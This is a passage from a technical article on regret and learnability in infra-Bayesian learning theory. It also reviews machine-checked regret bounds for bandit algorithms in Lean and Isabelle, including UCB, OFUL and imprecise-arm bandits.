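The first `sorry` stands for the proof that the learning family's average tends to 0, and the second for the proof that one term in a sum of nonnegative terms is at most the sum. Mathlib has the lemmas needed for both, although their names occasionally change.

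| Step | Mathlib lemma |
| --- | --- |
| The average converges, because each term is at most $\zeta_i$ | `Summable.of_nonneg_of_le` |
| One term is at most the whole sum | `Summable.le_tsum` |
| The prior probability outside a large finite set is small | `tendsto_tsum_compl_atTop_zero` |
| Finitely many regrets are all small at once | `Filter.eventually_all_finset` |
| A quantity between 0 and something that tends to 0 also tends to 0 | `squeeze_zero` |
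| Average loss and average infra-regret have the same minimizers | `Summable.tsum_sub` |
| For the proof by contradiction: "frequently" and "eventually" overlap | `Filter.Frequently.and_eventually` |

For the learning family, one could also use Mathlib's dominated convergence theorem for series, `tendsto_tsum_of_dominated_convergence`, which applies because each of the family's regrets tends to 0. Either way, the complete proof should fit in about forty lines. Applying it to `infraRegret` requires the bounds `h0` and `h1`, which hold because discounted losses lie between 0 and 1.

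The Lean statement is more general than the original in two ways. It doesn't assume that the class is countable, which follows from `hζ` and `hs` because a convergent sum can have only countably many positive terms. It also allows `F` to be any filter, so the same theorem covers an agent with a finite number of rounds as that number tends to infinity.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. An explicit rate would need assumptions beyond countability, because no rate holds for every countable class and prior. An example is the class of all pairs of HeavenHell environments in which hell lasts $k$ rounds, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. Every family of policies learns this class, because the regret from a wrong first step is $1-\gamma^k$, which tends to 0 as $\gamma \to 1$ for each $k$. If the two members of each pair are equally likely and the pair with duration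 $k$ has probability $2^{-k}$, the average regret is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, or about one in a million at $\gamma = 1-2^{-20}$. If instead the probability of a duration of at least $n$ is $1/(1+\log_2 n)$, the average regret at the same $\gamma$ is still above 0.015.

The theorem also does not provide an algorithm. Computing an optimal policy for a prior is usually intractable, and practical learning algorithms aim for low regret without being exactly optimal. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* therefore favors theorems about every policy with low regret over theorems about optimal policies alone.

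The restriction to countable classes is less serious for laws than for environments. Two-lever bandits with arbitrary real failure probabilities form an uncountable class, so no prior gives every member positive probability. But only countably many laws confine each lever's failure probability to an interval with rational endpoints. Suppose the true probabilities are $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.7071$ and $1/\pi \approx 0.3183$. The law with intervals from 0.70 to 0.71 and from 0.31 to 0.32 contains this bandit, and the lowest worst-case loss under that law is 0.32. If a family learns all these laws, its loss in the true bandit is at most 0.32 plus a term that tends to 0. Narrower intervals bring the limit of this bound arbitrarily close to $1/\pi$. The family thus learns every bandit in the class, even though its prior covers only countably many laws.

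Learning a class also guarantees little about situations that its laws describe poorly. An example adapted from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* has observations 0 and 1, where a 1 incurs a loss of 0.8. Action $b$ adds a loss of 0.2 and action $a$ adds none. Each law in the class confines the probability of a 1 to an interval, which is the same in every round and for both actions. The sensible policy always takes $a$, but another policy also learns the class. It takes $b$ as long as the observations have been 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches to $a$ forever once the pattern breaks.

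If the interval's upper end is below 1, the pattern is very unlikely to last. If it is 1, nature could continue the pattern, but showing a 1 every time raises the average loss from 0.6 to 0.8. Either way, the infra-regret tends to 0. But in an environment that really does alternate, this policy keeps incurring the loss from $b$ forever. We can rule the policy out by adding one law to the class, under which every odd-numbered observation is 0 and nature chooses the others freely. Under that law, the least worst-case loss is about 0.4 and this policy's loss is about 0.6, so its infra-regret stays near 0.2.

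### Average regret or uniform regret

Readers of the sequence questioned the use of an average. One commenter found it strange to weight laws by probability when the regret under each law is a worst case, and asked what could justify a probability distribution over laws if the truth lies outside the hypothesis space.

Kosoy replied that nobody has to use the average. *Uniform regret*, the largest regret in the class, is equally standard in classical theory, and her group's papers prove only uniform bounds. The average has a natural meaning as the gap between the agent's performance and that of an agent that knew the true law from the start. To choose the prior, one could start with a simplicity prior over hypotheses too complex to compute with, and replace each hypothesis with a tractable law that describes it more coarsely. The weights then allow more regret under complex laws, which take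 longer to learn. Kosoy added that a uniform bound is typically possible only if one limits the complexity of the hypotheses.

The environments with a temporary hell support that last point. At any fixed $\gamma$, a wrong first step costs nearly 1 when $k$ is large enough, so every deterministic policy has uniform regret 1. If $k$ is at most some fixed $K$, the uniform regret is at most $1-\gamma^K$, which tends to 0 as $\gamma \to 1$. In Lean, learnability and uniform learnability differ in the order of two quantifiers. Learnability requires that, for every law, the regret is eventually below $\varepsilon$, while uniform learnability requires that, eventually, the regret is below $\varepsilon$ for every law.

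Minimizing uniform regret can even remove the reason to learn. If we add the bird's environments $\mu$ and $\nu$ to the class with all the temporary hells, the larger class is still learnable, but every deterministic policy has a uniform regret of 1. All of these policies therefore count as optimal, including the one that always steps on lever 2. A non-dogmatic average avoids this because each law contributes to the average.

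Another commenter suggested treating uncertainty about laws like the uncertainty within them, by minimizing the largest regret over a credal set of laws. Kosoy had already mentioned a version of this, in which a set of priors replaces the single prior. A set with one prior gives the average regret, and the set of all priors gives the uniform regret. The direct proof above extends to any finite set of priors, provided that each law has positive probability under at least one of them. The agent must then minimize the largest average regret rather than the largest average loss. These can lead to different policies when there are several priors, because the average of the minimum losses subtracted in the regret depends on the prior.

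## Machine-checked regret bounds for ordinary bandits

Learnability guarantees only that regret tends to 0, while a regret bound also limits how large the regret can be after a given number of rounds. Lean has checked proofs of such bounds for *stochastic bandits*, in which every arm has one fixed reward distribution and successive rewards are independent.

Bandit theory usually works with rewards instead of losses and adds up regret over $T$ rounds without discounting. Let $\mu_a$ be the mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ the largest of these means, and $\Delta_a = \mu^*-\mu_a$ the *gap* of arm $a$. If the agent pulls arm $A_t$ in round $t$, its regret is

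$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{A_t}.$$

In the bird's first environment, lever 1 gives seeds with probability 0.8 and lever 2 with probability 0.5, so lever 2 has a gap of 0.3.

### How UCB chooses an arm

The upper-confidence-bound algorithm, UCB, first pulls each of the $K$ arms once. In every later round $t$, it picks the arm with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2c\sigma^2\log t}{N_a}},$$

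where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $N_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has pulled it. The constant $c > 0$ is a parameter, and $\sigma^2$ describes the spread of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma^2 = 1/4$ is large enough.

The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after 100 rounds the bird has pulled lever 1 eighty times, with an average of 0.8, and lever 2 twenty times, with an average of 0.5. With $c = 3$, the bonuses are 0.294 and 0.588, so lever 1 has the slightly higher total, 1.094 to 1.088, and the bird pulls it. Lever 1's bonus then shrinks with each pull while lever 2's slowly grows, and if the averages stay the same, the bird tries lever 2 again in round 104.

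### Why the regret is logarithmic

The proof first groups the rounds by arm. If $N_{T,a}$ is the number of pulls of arm $a$ in $T$ rounds, then

$$R_T = \sum_a \Delta_a N_{T,a}.$$

It is therefore enough to bound the expected number of pulls of each bad arm.

Next comes concentration. LeanBandits' *Concentration inequalities* defines a random variable $X$ as *$\sigma^2$-sub-Gaussian* if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every real $\lambda$. For $x > 0$ and $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality then gives

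$$\mathbb{P}(X\ge x) \le e^{-\lambda x+\lambda^2\sigma^2/2},$$

and choosing $\lambda = x/\sigma^2$ turns the right side into $e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. When independent variables are added, their parameters add too. So if each reward minus its mean is $\sigma^2$-sub-Gaussian, the average of $k$ rewards exceeds $\mu_a$ by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-k\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. Setting $\varepsilon$ equal to the bonus for $k$ pulls makes this probability $t^{-c}$, whatever $k$ is. The same bound holds for averages that are too low.

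Now suppose that UCB picks a bad arm $a$ in round $t > K$. At least one of the following must be true:

- the best arm's average plus its bonus is at most $\mu^*$;
- arm $a$'s average exceeds $\mu_a$ by at least its bonus;
- arm $a$'s bonus is at least $\Delta_a/2$.

Otherwise the best arm would score more than $\mu^*$, while arm $a$ would score less than $\mu_a+\Delta_a = \mu^*$. The third condition means that $N_a \le 8c\sigma^2\log t/\Delta_a^2$, which can be true for only a limited number of pulls. Each of the other two has probability at most $t^{1-c}$, because $N_a$ has fewer than $t$ possible values and each contributes at most $t^{-c}$. Including the initial pull,

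$$\mathbb{E}[N_{T,a}] \le \frac{8c\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta_a^2} + 1 + 2\sum_{t=K+1}^{T}t^{1-c}.$$

Multiplying by $\Delta_a$ and adding over the bad arms gives the regret bound. For $c > 2$ the last sum stays bounded as $T$ grows, so the regret grows at most logarithmically.

For the bird, with $c = 3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/4$, the regret is at most $20\log T+0.54$.

| Rounds | Bound on pulls of lever 2 | Bound on regret | Regret of always pulling lever 2 |
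| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 309 | 93 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 462 | 139 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 616 | 185 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 923 | 277 | 300,000 |

At 100 rounds the bound is useless, since it exceeds the regret of the worst possible policy.

The bound also carries over to discounted regret. Choose a random number of rounds $G$ that equals $T$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T-1}$. Discounted regret is then $1-\gamma$ times the expected value of $R_G$. The mean of $G$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the logarithm is concave, so a bound of $C\log T+D$ for every $T$ becomes

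$$(1-\gamma)\Big(C\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+D\Big).$$

For the bird at $\gamma = 0.9999$, this is about 0.018. It tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1, so UCB learns the class of all stochastic bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, and it doesn't take $\gamma$ as an input.

No reasonable algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than $\log T$. *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* cites a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins that any reasonable algorithm pulls each bad arm at least on the order of $\log T/\Delta_a^2$ times in the long run. "Reasonable" excludes policies such as always pulling arm 1, which has no regret when arm 1 is best.

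### A random number of pulls

The step that counts the possible values of $N_a$ takes one line on paper but took much more work in Lean, because how often the algorithm pulls an arm depends on the arm's earlier rewards. An average over such a sample behaves differently from an average over a fixed number of pulls. Suppose lever 2 gives seeds half the time, and the bird pulls it once, then a second time only if the first pull gives seeds. The average reward is 0 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.25 and 1 with probability 0.25, so its expected value is 0.375 rather than 0.5.

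In *LeanBandits*, Degenne (2025) left a TODO at this point in the proof for a simpler algorithm, noting that a rigorous argument had to identify the sample averages with averages of independent draws. A later version, LeanBandits' *Stochastic multi-armed bandits*, defines the $n$-th reward of an arm as the reward received at its $n$-th pull. If that pull never happens, the definition uses a reward from an independent stream instead. One must then prove that these rewards are independent and follow the arm's reward distribution, even though the time of the $n$-th pull is random.

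The *array model* avoids this by drawing the rewards in advance. Each arm has an infinite column of independent rewards $\omega_{0,a}, \omega_{1,a}, \dots$, and each pull reveals the next entry. Let $N_{t,a}$ be the number of pulls of arm $a$ in the first $t$ rounds and $S_{t,a}$ the sum of their rewards. Then $S_{t,a}$ is the sum of the first $N_{t,a}$ entries, so for every fixed $k$ and every measurable set $B$ of real numbers,

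$$\mathbb{P}(N_{t,a}=k \text{ and } S_{t,a}\in B) \le \mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_{s<k}\omega_{s,a}\in B\Big).$$

The right side involves a fixed number of independent rewards, so the concentration bound applies. Summing over $k$ covers every possible number of pulls. The result also holds for the original interaction because the algorithm and environment determine the joint distribution of actions and rewards.

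The sum in the informal text that accompanies the Lean code covers only $k < t$, so it omits the case where the algorithm has pulled arm $a$ in all $t$ rounds. If there is only one arm, this always happens, so the printed inequality would bound a probability of 1 by 0. A Lean proof would have to include $k = t$.

### The Lean theorems

LeanBandits has regret bounds for two algorithms. The simpler one, *Explore-Then-Commit*, pulls each arm $m$ times and then always pulls the arm with the highest average. The theorem in the 2025 text states that if every arm is 1-sub-Gaussian and $T \ge Km$, then

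$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le m\sum_a\Delta_a + (T-Km)\sum_a\Delta_a\,e^{-m\Delta_a^2/4}.$$

The first term accounts for the regret from exploring, and the second for the regret from committing to a bad arm. The bird's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the doubled rewards are still 1-sub-Gaussian after subtracting the mean, and the gap becomes 0.6. Applying the theorem to the doubled rewards and halving the result gives a regret of at most 26 for $m = 76$ and $T = 10{,}000$. This is much lower than the bound for UCB, but choosing an $m$ this good requires knowing the gap and the number of rounds. With the same $m$, the bound for a million rounds is 344, compared with 277 for UCB.

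A literal translation of the theorem's assumption would make it nearly empty. If $X$ itself satisfies the definition of sub-Gaussian, its mean must be 0. For small $\lambda$, the left side of the inequality is about $1+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, while the right side exceeds 1 only by a multiple of $\lambda^2$. Taking $\lambda$ positive and then negative rules out any nonzero mean. Applied to the rewards themselves, the assumption would therefore give all arms the same mean, and the regret would always be 0. The informal proof subtracts the means, and so does the Lean statement for UCB in Lean Machine Learning's tutorial, shown here with some names changed and its parts reordered:

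```lean
theorem ucb_regret [Nonempty (Fin K)] (T : ℕ)
    (c_pos : 0 < c) (σ2_ne : σ2 ≠ 0)
    (subG : ∀ a, HasSubgaussianMGF (fun r ↦ r - (ν a)[id]) σ2 (ν a))
    (run : IsAlgEnvSeq A R (ucbAlgorithm hK (c * σ2)) (stationaryEnv ν) P) :
    P[regret ν A T] ≤ ∑ a, (gap ν a * (2 + 2 * (constSum c T).toReal)
      + 8 * c * σ2 * log (T + 1) / gap ν a)
```

Here `Fin K` is the set of arms, `ν a` is the reward distribution of arm `a`, and `(ν a)[id]` is its mean. The assumption `run` is that the actions `A` and rewards `R` come from running UCB on the bandit, and `subG` is the sub-Gaussian condition. The conclusion bounds the expected regret after `T` rounds.

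The sum includes the best arm, whose gap is 0. Because Lean defines division by zero as 0, that arm correctly contributes nothing. `constSum`, which the tutorial does not define, presumably adds up the probabilities that confidence bounds fail, like the sum of $t^{1-c}$ above. If so, the theorem holds for every positive $c$ but is useful only for larger values. At $c = 1$ the sum grows as fast as the number of rounds, and the bound is worse than the trivial one.

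The formalization also needs two definitions of some quantities. For example, UCB computes an average reward from a finite history, while the proof treats it as a random variable on the whole probability space. The function that selects the highest-scoring arm must be measurable even when arms tie, so the library uses `measurableArgmax`.

In April 2026, Lean Machine Learning, which continues LeanBandits, listed only these two bounds and described them as a first proof of concept. The project aims to become a general library for machine-learning theory and has a public roadmap that suggests work for contributors. Degenne also planned a tool to translate each algorithm from real numbers to floating-point numbers. Experiments could then run a translated version of the algorithm that the theorem covers instead of a separately written program, although the theorem would not apply directly to the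 rounded arithmetic.

### Contradictory assumptions in an Isabelle entry

The AFP contains another entry on UCB, *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (Faber, 2025). Its abstract describes a formal verification of the algorithm and its regret bounds, but the entry proves less than that.

The entry uses *locales*, Isabelle's named collections of objects and assumptions. They assume a finite set $A$ of arms, a number $\mu_a$ for each arm, a best arm in $A$, a measurable policy, and pull counts that add up to the number of rounds. Later locales introduce rewards, but nothing requires $\mu_a$ to be the mean reward of arm $a$ or the policy to follow UCB. The link with UCB is a further assumption of the final theorem.

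*Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (Faber, 2026), the document with the full source, proves that regret is the sum over arms of each arm's gap times its pull count. It also proves Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed number of independent, bounded rewards, and shows that choosing a bad arm requires one of two confidence bounds to fail or be too wide. But the final result, `theorem-15-4`, assumes both main steps: the bound on expected pulls, and the bound of $2\delta$ on the probability of pulling a bad arm again after many pulls. No theorem in the entry derives the second bound, and deriving it would require handling a random number of pulls.

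The final theorem also requires $\Delta_a > 0$ for every arm in $A$. The best arm is in $A$ and has gap 0, so no bandit satisfies the assumptions. Isabelle correctly accepts the proof because contradictory assumptions imply every statement, including that the expected regret is at most $-1$. The last nontrivial proof step cites the facts that the best arm is in $A$ and that no number is less than itself, so the automated prover probably used the contradiction.

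Excluding the best arm would not be enough to repair the theorem. It also requires a single number $\delta$ to equal $1/t^\varepsilon$ for every round $t$ in a range, which is impossible if the range contains more than one round. And it uses the same threshold on the number of pulls for every arm, although the threshold depends on the arm's gap. A corrected version needs a separate $\delta_t$ for each round and a separate threshold for each bad arm. A library can guard against such errors by including, with each regret bound, a proof that a specific two-armed bandit satisfies all the bound's assumptions.

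### One concentration condition for many algorithms

Many algorithms, like UCB, choose the arm with the highest plausible reward. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reduces their regret proofs to one probabilistic condition and two deterministic lemmas.

The condition requires that, for each arm $i$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average $\hat\mu_i(m)$ of the first $m$ rewards is within a radius $r_i(m)$ of the true mean for every $m \le T$ at once. With $b = \log(1/\delta)$ and a constant $c_1$, the radius is

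$$r_i(m) = \sigma_i\sqrt{\frac{2b}{m}} + \frac{c_1 b}{m}.$$

By the first lemma, $r_i(m)$ falls to $\Delta_i/4$ or less after some number $m_0$ of pulls. By the second, if the algorithm pulls the bad arm $i$ again after that, the average for arm $i$ or for the best arm must be wrong by at least $\Delta_i/4$. With $\delta = 1/(KT)$, all the confidence bounds hold with probability at least $1-1/T$. The cases where a bound fails add at most one expected pull, because there are only $T$ rounds.

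The next claim in the published proof is that no error as large as $\Delta_i/4$ can occur while the confidence bounds hold. This is correct for arm $i$, which the algorithm has pulled many times, but not for the best arm. If the bird has pulled lever 1 only once and got nothing, the lever's average is wrong by 0.8. The confidence radius after one pull is larger than 0.8, so the bound holds even though the error is far larger than $\Delta_i/4$, which is 0.075.

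The repair uses the best arm's average plus its radius, which is at least $\mu^*$ whenever the confidence bound holds. In Lean, the argument is an inequality between real numbers (a sketch, not compiled code):

```lean
theorem gap_le {Arm : Type} (μ mean rad : Arm → ℝ) (best a : Arm)
    (hbest : μ best ≤ mean best + rad best)
    (ha : mean a ≤ μ a + rad a)
    (hpick : mean best + rad best ≤ mean a + rad a) :
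    μ best - μ a ≤ 2 * rad a := by
  linarith
```

The first two assumptions are the confidence bounds, and `hpick` is the assumption that the algorithm prefers arm `a`. Lean's `linarith` tactic combines the three inequalities. The algorithm therefore cannot pull arm `a` once the arm's confidence radius is below half the gap. With Krishnamurthy's radius for ordinary UCB, $\sqrt{2\log T/m}$, and $T = 10{,}000$, this happens after the bird has pulled lever 2 819 times. Shrinking the radius below a quarter of the gap would take 3,275 pulls.

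Krishnamurthy also cites Hoeffding's inequality as proof that ordinary UCB satisfies the condition with $\sigma_i^2 = 1/4$. But the condition must hold for all sample sizes at once, and Hoeffding's inequality covers only one at a time. UCB's radius is wide enough for a union bound to extend the result to all of them. The radius fails for each $m$ with probability at most $2T^{-4}$, so it fails for some $m \le T$ with probability at most $2T^{-3}$. A formal proof would need this extra step, and the condition would need a larger $\sigma_i^2$.

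This structure suits a library because the lemma above does not depend on how an algorithm computes its averages or radii. Each new algorithm needs only a concentration theorem and a proof that its radius shrinks. Krishnamurthy applies the method to UCB-V, which estimates each arm's variance, and to linear and Gaussian-process bandits with finitely many arms. Rewards with very heavy tails need a more robust estimate of the mean, but the rest of the proof stays the same. For linear bandits, the model can be wrong as long as its error for each arm is at most a fixed fraction, below one half, of that arm's gap. The method does not cover adversarial bandits, general contextual bandits, or bounds that hold uniformly over all gaps.

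### Linear bandits and twelve axioms

In a linear bandit, each arm has a known feature vector $x$, and its mean reward is $x^\top\theta^*$ for an unknown vector $\theta^*$ shared by all arms, so pulling one arm gives information about others. OFUL estimates $\theta^*$ by regularized least squares and adds to each arm's estimated reward a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$, where the matrix $V$ records which feature vectors the algorithm has tried.

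*bandit theory part ii* (2016) divides the regret proof into two parts. A martingale argument shows that, with high probability, the estimates stay within their confidence bounds in all rounds. The regret in each round is then at most twice the bonus, and a calculation with $V$ bounds the sum of the squared bonuses. The martingale argument is harder to mechanize because the estimates depend on data that the algorithm itself chose to collect.

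*Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (Basu, 2026) uses a version of OFUL to decide which doped materials to simulate next. A statistical model that takes little compute replaces most of the simulations. The accompanying Lean development has 1,826 lines and 57 theorems, with no unfinished proofs but 12 axioms.

Axioms have no proof either, but they do not count as a `sorry`. At most three of the twelve can be Lean's standard ones. The others could state harmless facts, or they could state the whole martingale argument, in which case Lean would have checked only the algebra that follows from it. A false axiom would be worse, because it could make every theorem that relies on it worthless. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind any theorem, which is more informative than the number of theorems. Stating the concentration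 result as an assumption of each theorem would also be clearer, since readers could see it in the statement.

The article itself credits Lean with a different result, that errors in the cheap model cannot accumulate without limit. It reports that none of 60 simulated runs exceeded the OFUL regret bound. This is weak evidence that the bound has been proved, since regret bounds are usually far above the regret seen in practice.

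### Other regret results in proof assistants

In an *adversarial bandit*, an opponent chooses the losses in every round, and regret compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight. As *bandit theory part i* (2016) explains, this regret has two versions, which can differ when the opponent reacts to the agent's choices. One takes the best arm for each outcome and then averages, and the other averages before taking the best arm, so a formal statement has to specify the order.

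*An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial $m$-Set Bandits* (2026) comes with a Lean formalization for a setting in which the agent chooses $m$ arms at a time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the formalization. Separate instances of the same model compared it with the paper, and the human authors reviewed their reports. This is less direct than having people check the formal statements themselves, as Mayer did, and instances of the same model may miss the same errors.

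*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) also includes Lean code. The paper builds on *policy regret*, which accounts for how different actions would have changed later losses. Infra-regret needs the same kind of comparison because an environment may respond to the whole history.

| Classical result | Machine-checked version |
| --- | --- |
| Explore-Then-Commit and UCB | in Lean Machine Learning |
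| Linear bandits (OFUL) | Lean development with 12 axioms |
| Adversarial $m$-set bandits | separate Lean formalization |
| Online learning with full feedback | not listed in Lean Machine Learning |
| Thompson sampling and Bayesian regret | not listed |
| Lower bounds such as Lai and Robbins's | not listed |
| Regret in unknown Markov decision processes | not listed |

The last four may exist in separate repositories, as the adversarial formalization does. Of these, regret in unknown Markov decision processes is probably the most important for infra-Bayesian theory. The bandit proofs rely on independent rewards from each arm, but in a decision process, an action also changes which states the agent can learn about next.

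## Regret bounds for bandits with imprecise arms

The UCB guarantee assumes that each arm has one fixed reward distribution. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) instead gives each arm an unknown credal set. This is the simplest infra-Bayesian setting with explicit regret bounds, because it has no states and therefore no traps.

Suppose the bird's levers can give nothing, one seed or two, with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. Lever 1 gives at least one seed with probability 0.8, and lever 2 with probability 0.5. The bird doesn't know these probabilities. Nature decides whether a successful pull gives one seed or two, and it can decide differently each round, after seeing the history and the bird's choice.

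In general, there is a set $\mathcal A$ of arms, possibly infinite, a set $\mathcal D$ of outcomes, and a known reward $r(x,y)$ for getting outcome $y$ from arm $x$. A hypothesis $H$ assigns each arm a credal set $H(x)$ over outcomes. The *guaranteed value* of an arm is its worst-case expected reward,

$$v_H(x) = \min_{\zeta\in H(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\zeta}[r(x,y)],$$

which is 0.4 for lever 1 and 0.25 for lever 2. The regret of a policy $\varphi$ over $T$ rounds is

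$$\mathrm{Reg}_H(\varphi;T) = T\max_{x}v_H(x) - \min_{\nu}\mathbb{E}_{\varphi\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big],$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the copolicies that always choose from $H(x_t)$. This is infra-regret without discounting. Nature can hold every arm to its guaranteed value in every round, so no policy can guarantee more than the first term. If the bird always pulls lever 2, nature can give it one seed at a time, and the regret after 1,000 rounds is 150.

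### Why the ordinary UCB proof fails

The ordinary proof needs each arm's average reward to settle near a fixed mean, as in Krishnamurthy's condition. Lever 2 has no such mean, since its long-run average can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5 and need not converge. The array model fails too, because it draws the rewards in advance, which is impossible when nature reacts to the history. Azuma–Hoeffding, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for adaptively chosen distributions, still applies, but it only shows that an arm's average reward is close to the average of the means nature chose.

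The last step of the proof, which counts pulls of bad arms, also fails. Suppose nature always gives one seed from a successful pull of lever 1 and two from lever 2. The levers then average 0.4 and 0.5, so UCB soon pulls lever 2 almost every time, although its guaranteed value is lower. The number of "bad" pulls grows linearly, yet the bird earns 0.1 more per round than the benchmark, so the formula $R_T = \sum_a\Delta_aN_{T,a}$ no longer describes the regret.

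### Linear hypothesis classes

Kosoy's algorithm learns the constraints on nature instead of the mean rewards. To make this possible with infinitely many arms, the thesis makes four assumptions:

- Each credal set consists of all distributions whose mean outcome lies in some set.
- That set is the part of $\mathcal D$ that satisfies some linear equations.
- The reward is convex in the outcome, and changes by at most the distance between outcomes. When $\mathcal D$ is the set of distributions on a finite set, this distance is the sum of the absolute differences.
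- The equations have the form $F(x,\theta,y) = 0$, where the unknown vector $\theta$ belongs to a compact subset $\mathcal H$ of a space $\mathcal Z$. The map $F$ takes values in a space $\mathcal W$, is continuous in $x$, and is linear in $\theta$ and in $y$ separately.

Write $K_\theta(x)$ for the solutions $y$ of this equation. For the bird, $y = (y_0,y_1,y_2)$ contains the probabilities of zero, one and two seeds, $\theta = (p_1,p_2,1)$, and

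$$F(x,\theta,y) = \theta_x\,(y_0+y_1+y_2) - \theta_3\,(y_1+y_2).$$

In another of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights while residents choose between the beach and the cinema. The expected total number of these trips is fixed but unknown, but the split between the two can change unpredictably.

Equations alone can't describe some simple bandits, such as the earlier lever that fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7, which needs inequalities. If the reward is the only feedback and enters the outcome only as a number, the second assumption allows only a fixed mean or no constraint at all.

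Ordinary linear bandits should be a special case of bandits with imprecise arms, but the published construction uses $F(x,z,y) = (x^\top z)y_0 - y_1$, which is not linear in $z$ because $z = 0$ gives $-y_1$ instead of 0. A Lean formalization would require a proof of linearity, so it could not use the construction as published. Adding a constant coordinate equal to 1 to $z$, and multiplying $y_1$ by it, repairs the construction and raises the dimension by one.

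### The parameters

The bounds depend on the dimensions $D_Z$ and $D_W$ of $\mathcal Z$ and $\mathcal W$, the range $C$ of the reward, and two less familiar numbers.

$R$ measures how unevenly $F$ responds to changes in the outcome. Define the size of $w\in\mathcal W$ by the change in outcome needed to produce it where $F$ is least sensitive:

$$\|w\| = \max_{x,\theta}\ \min_{y:\,F(x,\theta,y)=w}\|y\|, \qquad R = \max_{x,\theta}\ \max_{\|y\|\le1}\|F(x,\theta,y)\|.$$

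For the bird, the sensitivity at lever $x$ is the larger of $p_x$ and $1-p_x$. It ranges from 0.5 to 1, so $R = 2$.

$S$ measures how sharply the solutions of the equations cut through the boundary of $\mathcal D$. It is the smallest value, over all arms and hypotheses, of

$$\inf_{p}\ \frac{d(p,\mathcal D)}{d(p,\,K_\theta(x)\cap\mathcal D)},$$

where $p$ ranges over the solutions outside $\mathcal D$ that lie in the smallest plane containing it. If $\mathcal D$ is a disc of radius 1, a line through the center gives 1, and a tangent gives 0. A small $S$ means that an average outcome can nearly satisfy the equations while being far from every outcome that satisfies them exactly. If a hypothesis fixes the probabilities of $m$ logically independent events on a finite set, the ratio is at least $1/m$. It is 1 for a single event or a single conditional probability, so $S = 1$ for the bird.

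The bounds contain $1/S$, and a tangent gives $S = 0$. Lean defines $1/0$ as $0$, which would make the bounds small when they should be infinite, so the theorem needs the assumption $S > 0$. Ordinary bandits need a separate convention, because their equations have a single solution in the plane and the infimum defining $S$ is over an empty set. Kosoy takes $S = 1$ in that case.

### The IUCB algorithm

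IUCB, short for "imprecise UCB", keeps a set $\mathcal H_k$ of plausible hypotheses, starting with $\mathcal H_0 = \mathcal H$. It works in cycles with a fixed parameter $\eta$:

1. Choose the hypothesis $\theta_k$ in $\mathcal H_k$ that promises the highest guaranteed value, and let $x_k$ be its best arm.
2. Pull $x_k$ repeatedly. After each pull, compute the average outcome $\bar y$ of the $\tau$ pulls in this cycle, and stop when
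$$\sqrt{\tau}\,\max_{\theta\in\mathcal H_k}\|F(x_k,\theta,\bar y)\| \ge 2(D_Z+1)\eta.$$
3. Let $\mathcal H_{k+1}$ contain the $\theta\in\mathcal H_k$ with $\|F(x_k,\theta,\bar y)\| \le \eta/\sqrt\tau$.

In the thesis, $\|F(x_k,\theta,\bar y)\|$ is written as the distance from $\theta$ to a subspace of a larger space, which is constructed as a quotient. The proofs of Lemmas A.1 and A.8 together show that the norm equals this distance, so a mechanization can use the norm, which is simpler, and leave out the larger space.

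For the bird, $\|F(x,\theta,\bar y)\|$ is twice the difference between $p_x$ and the fraction of pulls that gave seeds. Suppose there are a million rounds and $\eta \approx 25.9$, the value given by the theorem below for finite outcome sets. At first every probability is plausible, so the bird might start with lever 1. If it gets seeds on 80 per cent of pulls, the cycle ends after about 16,700 pulls, and the bird concludes that $p_1$ is between 0.7 and 0.9. Lever 2 could still have $p_2 = 1$, so the bird pulls it next. After about 42,900 pulls with seeds half the time, the bird concludes that $p_2$ is between 0.4375 and 0.5625. The guaranteed expected reward is now at most 0.28 for lever 2 and at least 0.35 for lever 1, so the bird never returns to lever 2. The total regret is about 6,400 if nature always gives one seed.

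### Upper bounds

Let $c_0 = 1/\ln\frac{1}{1-e^{-2}} \approx 6.88$. Theorem 6.1 states that for some absolute constant $c > 0$, every $\delta > 0$ and every $\theta\in\mathcal H$, the regret of IUCB is at most

$$\begin{aligned}
&8\eta\,(S^{-1}+1)\,D_Z(D_Z+1)\sqrt{c_0T\ln\tfrac{D_ZR}{\delta}} \;+\; c_0CD_Z^2\ln\tfrac{D_ZR}{\delta}\\
&+\;(S^{-1}+1)\,D_Z(36D_Z+8)\,T\delta \;+\; CD_WT^2(T+1)\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{c\,\eta^2}{R^2D_W^{5/3}}\Big).
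\end{aligned}$$

With $\delta = 1/\sqrt T$ and $\eta$ of order $RD_W^{5/6}\sqrt{\ln(CD_WT)}$, this is

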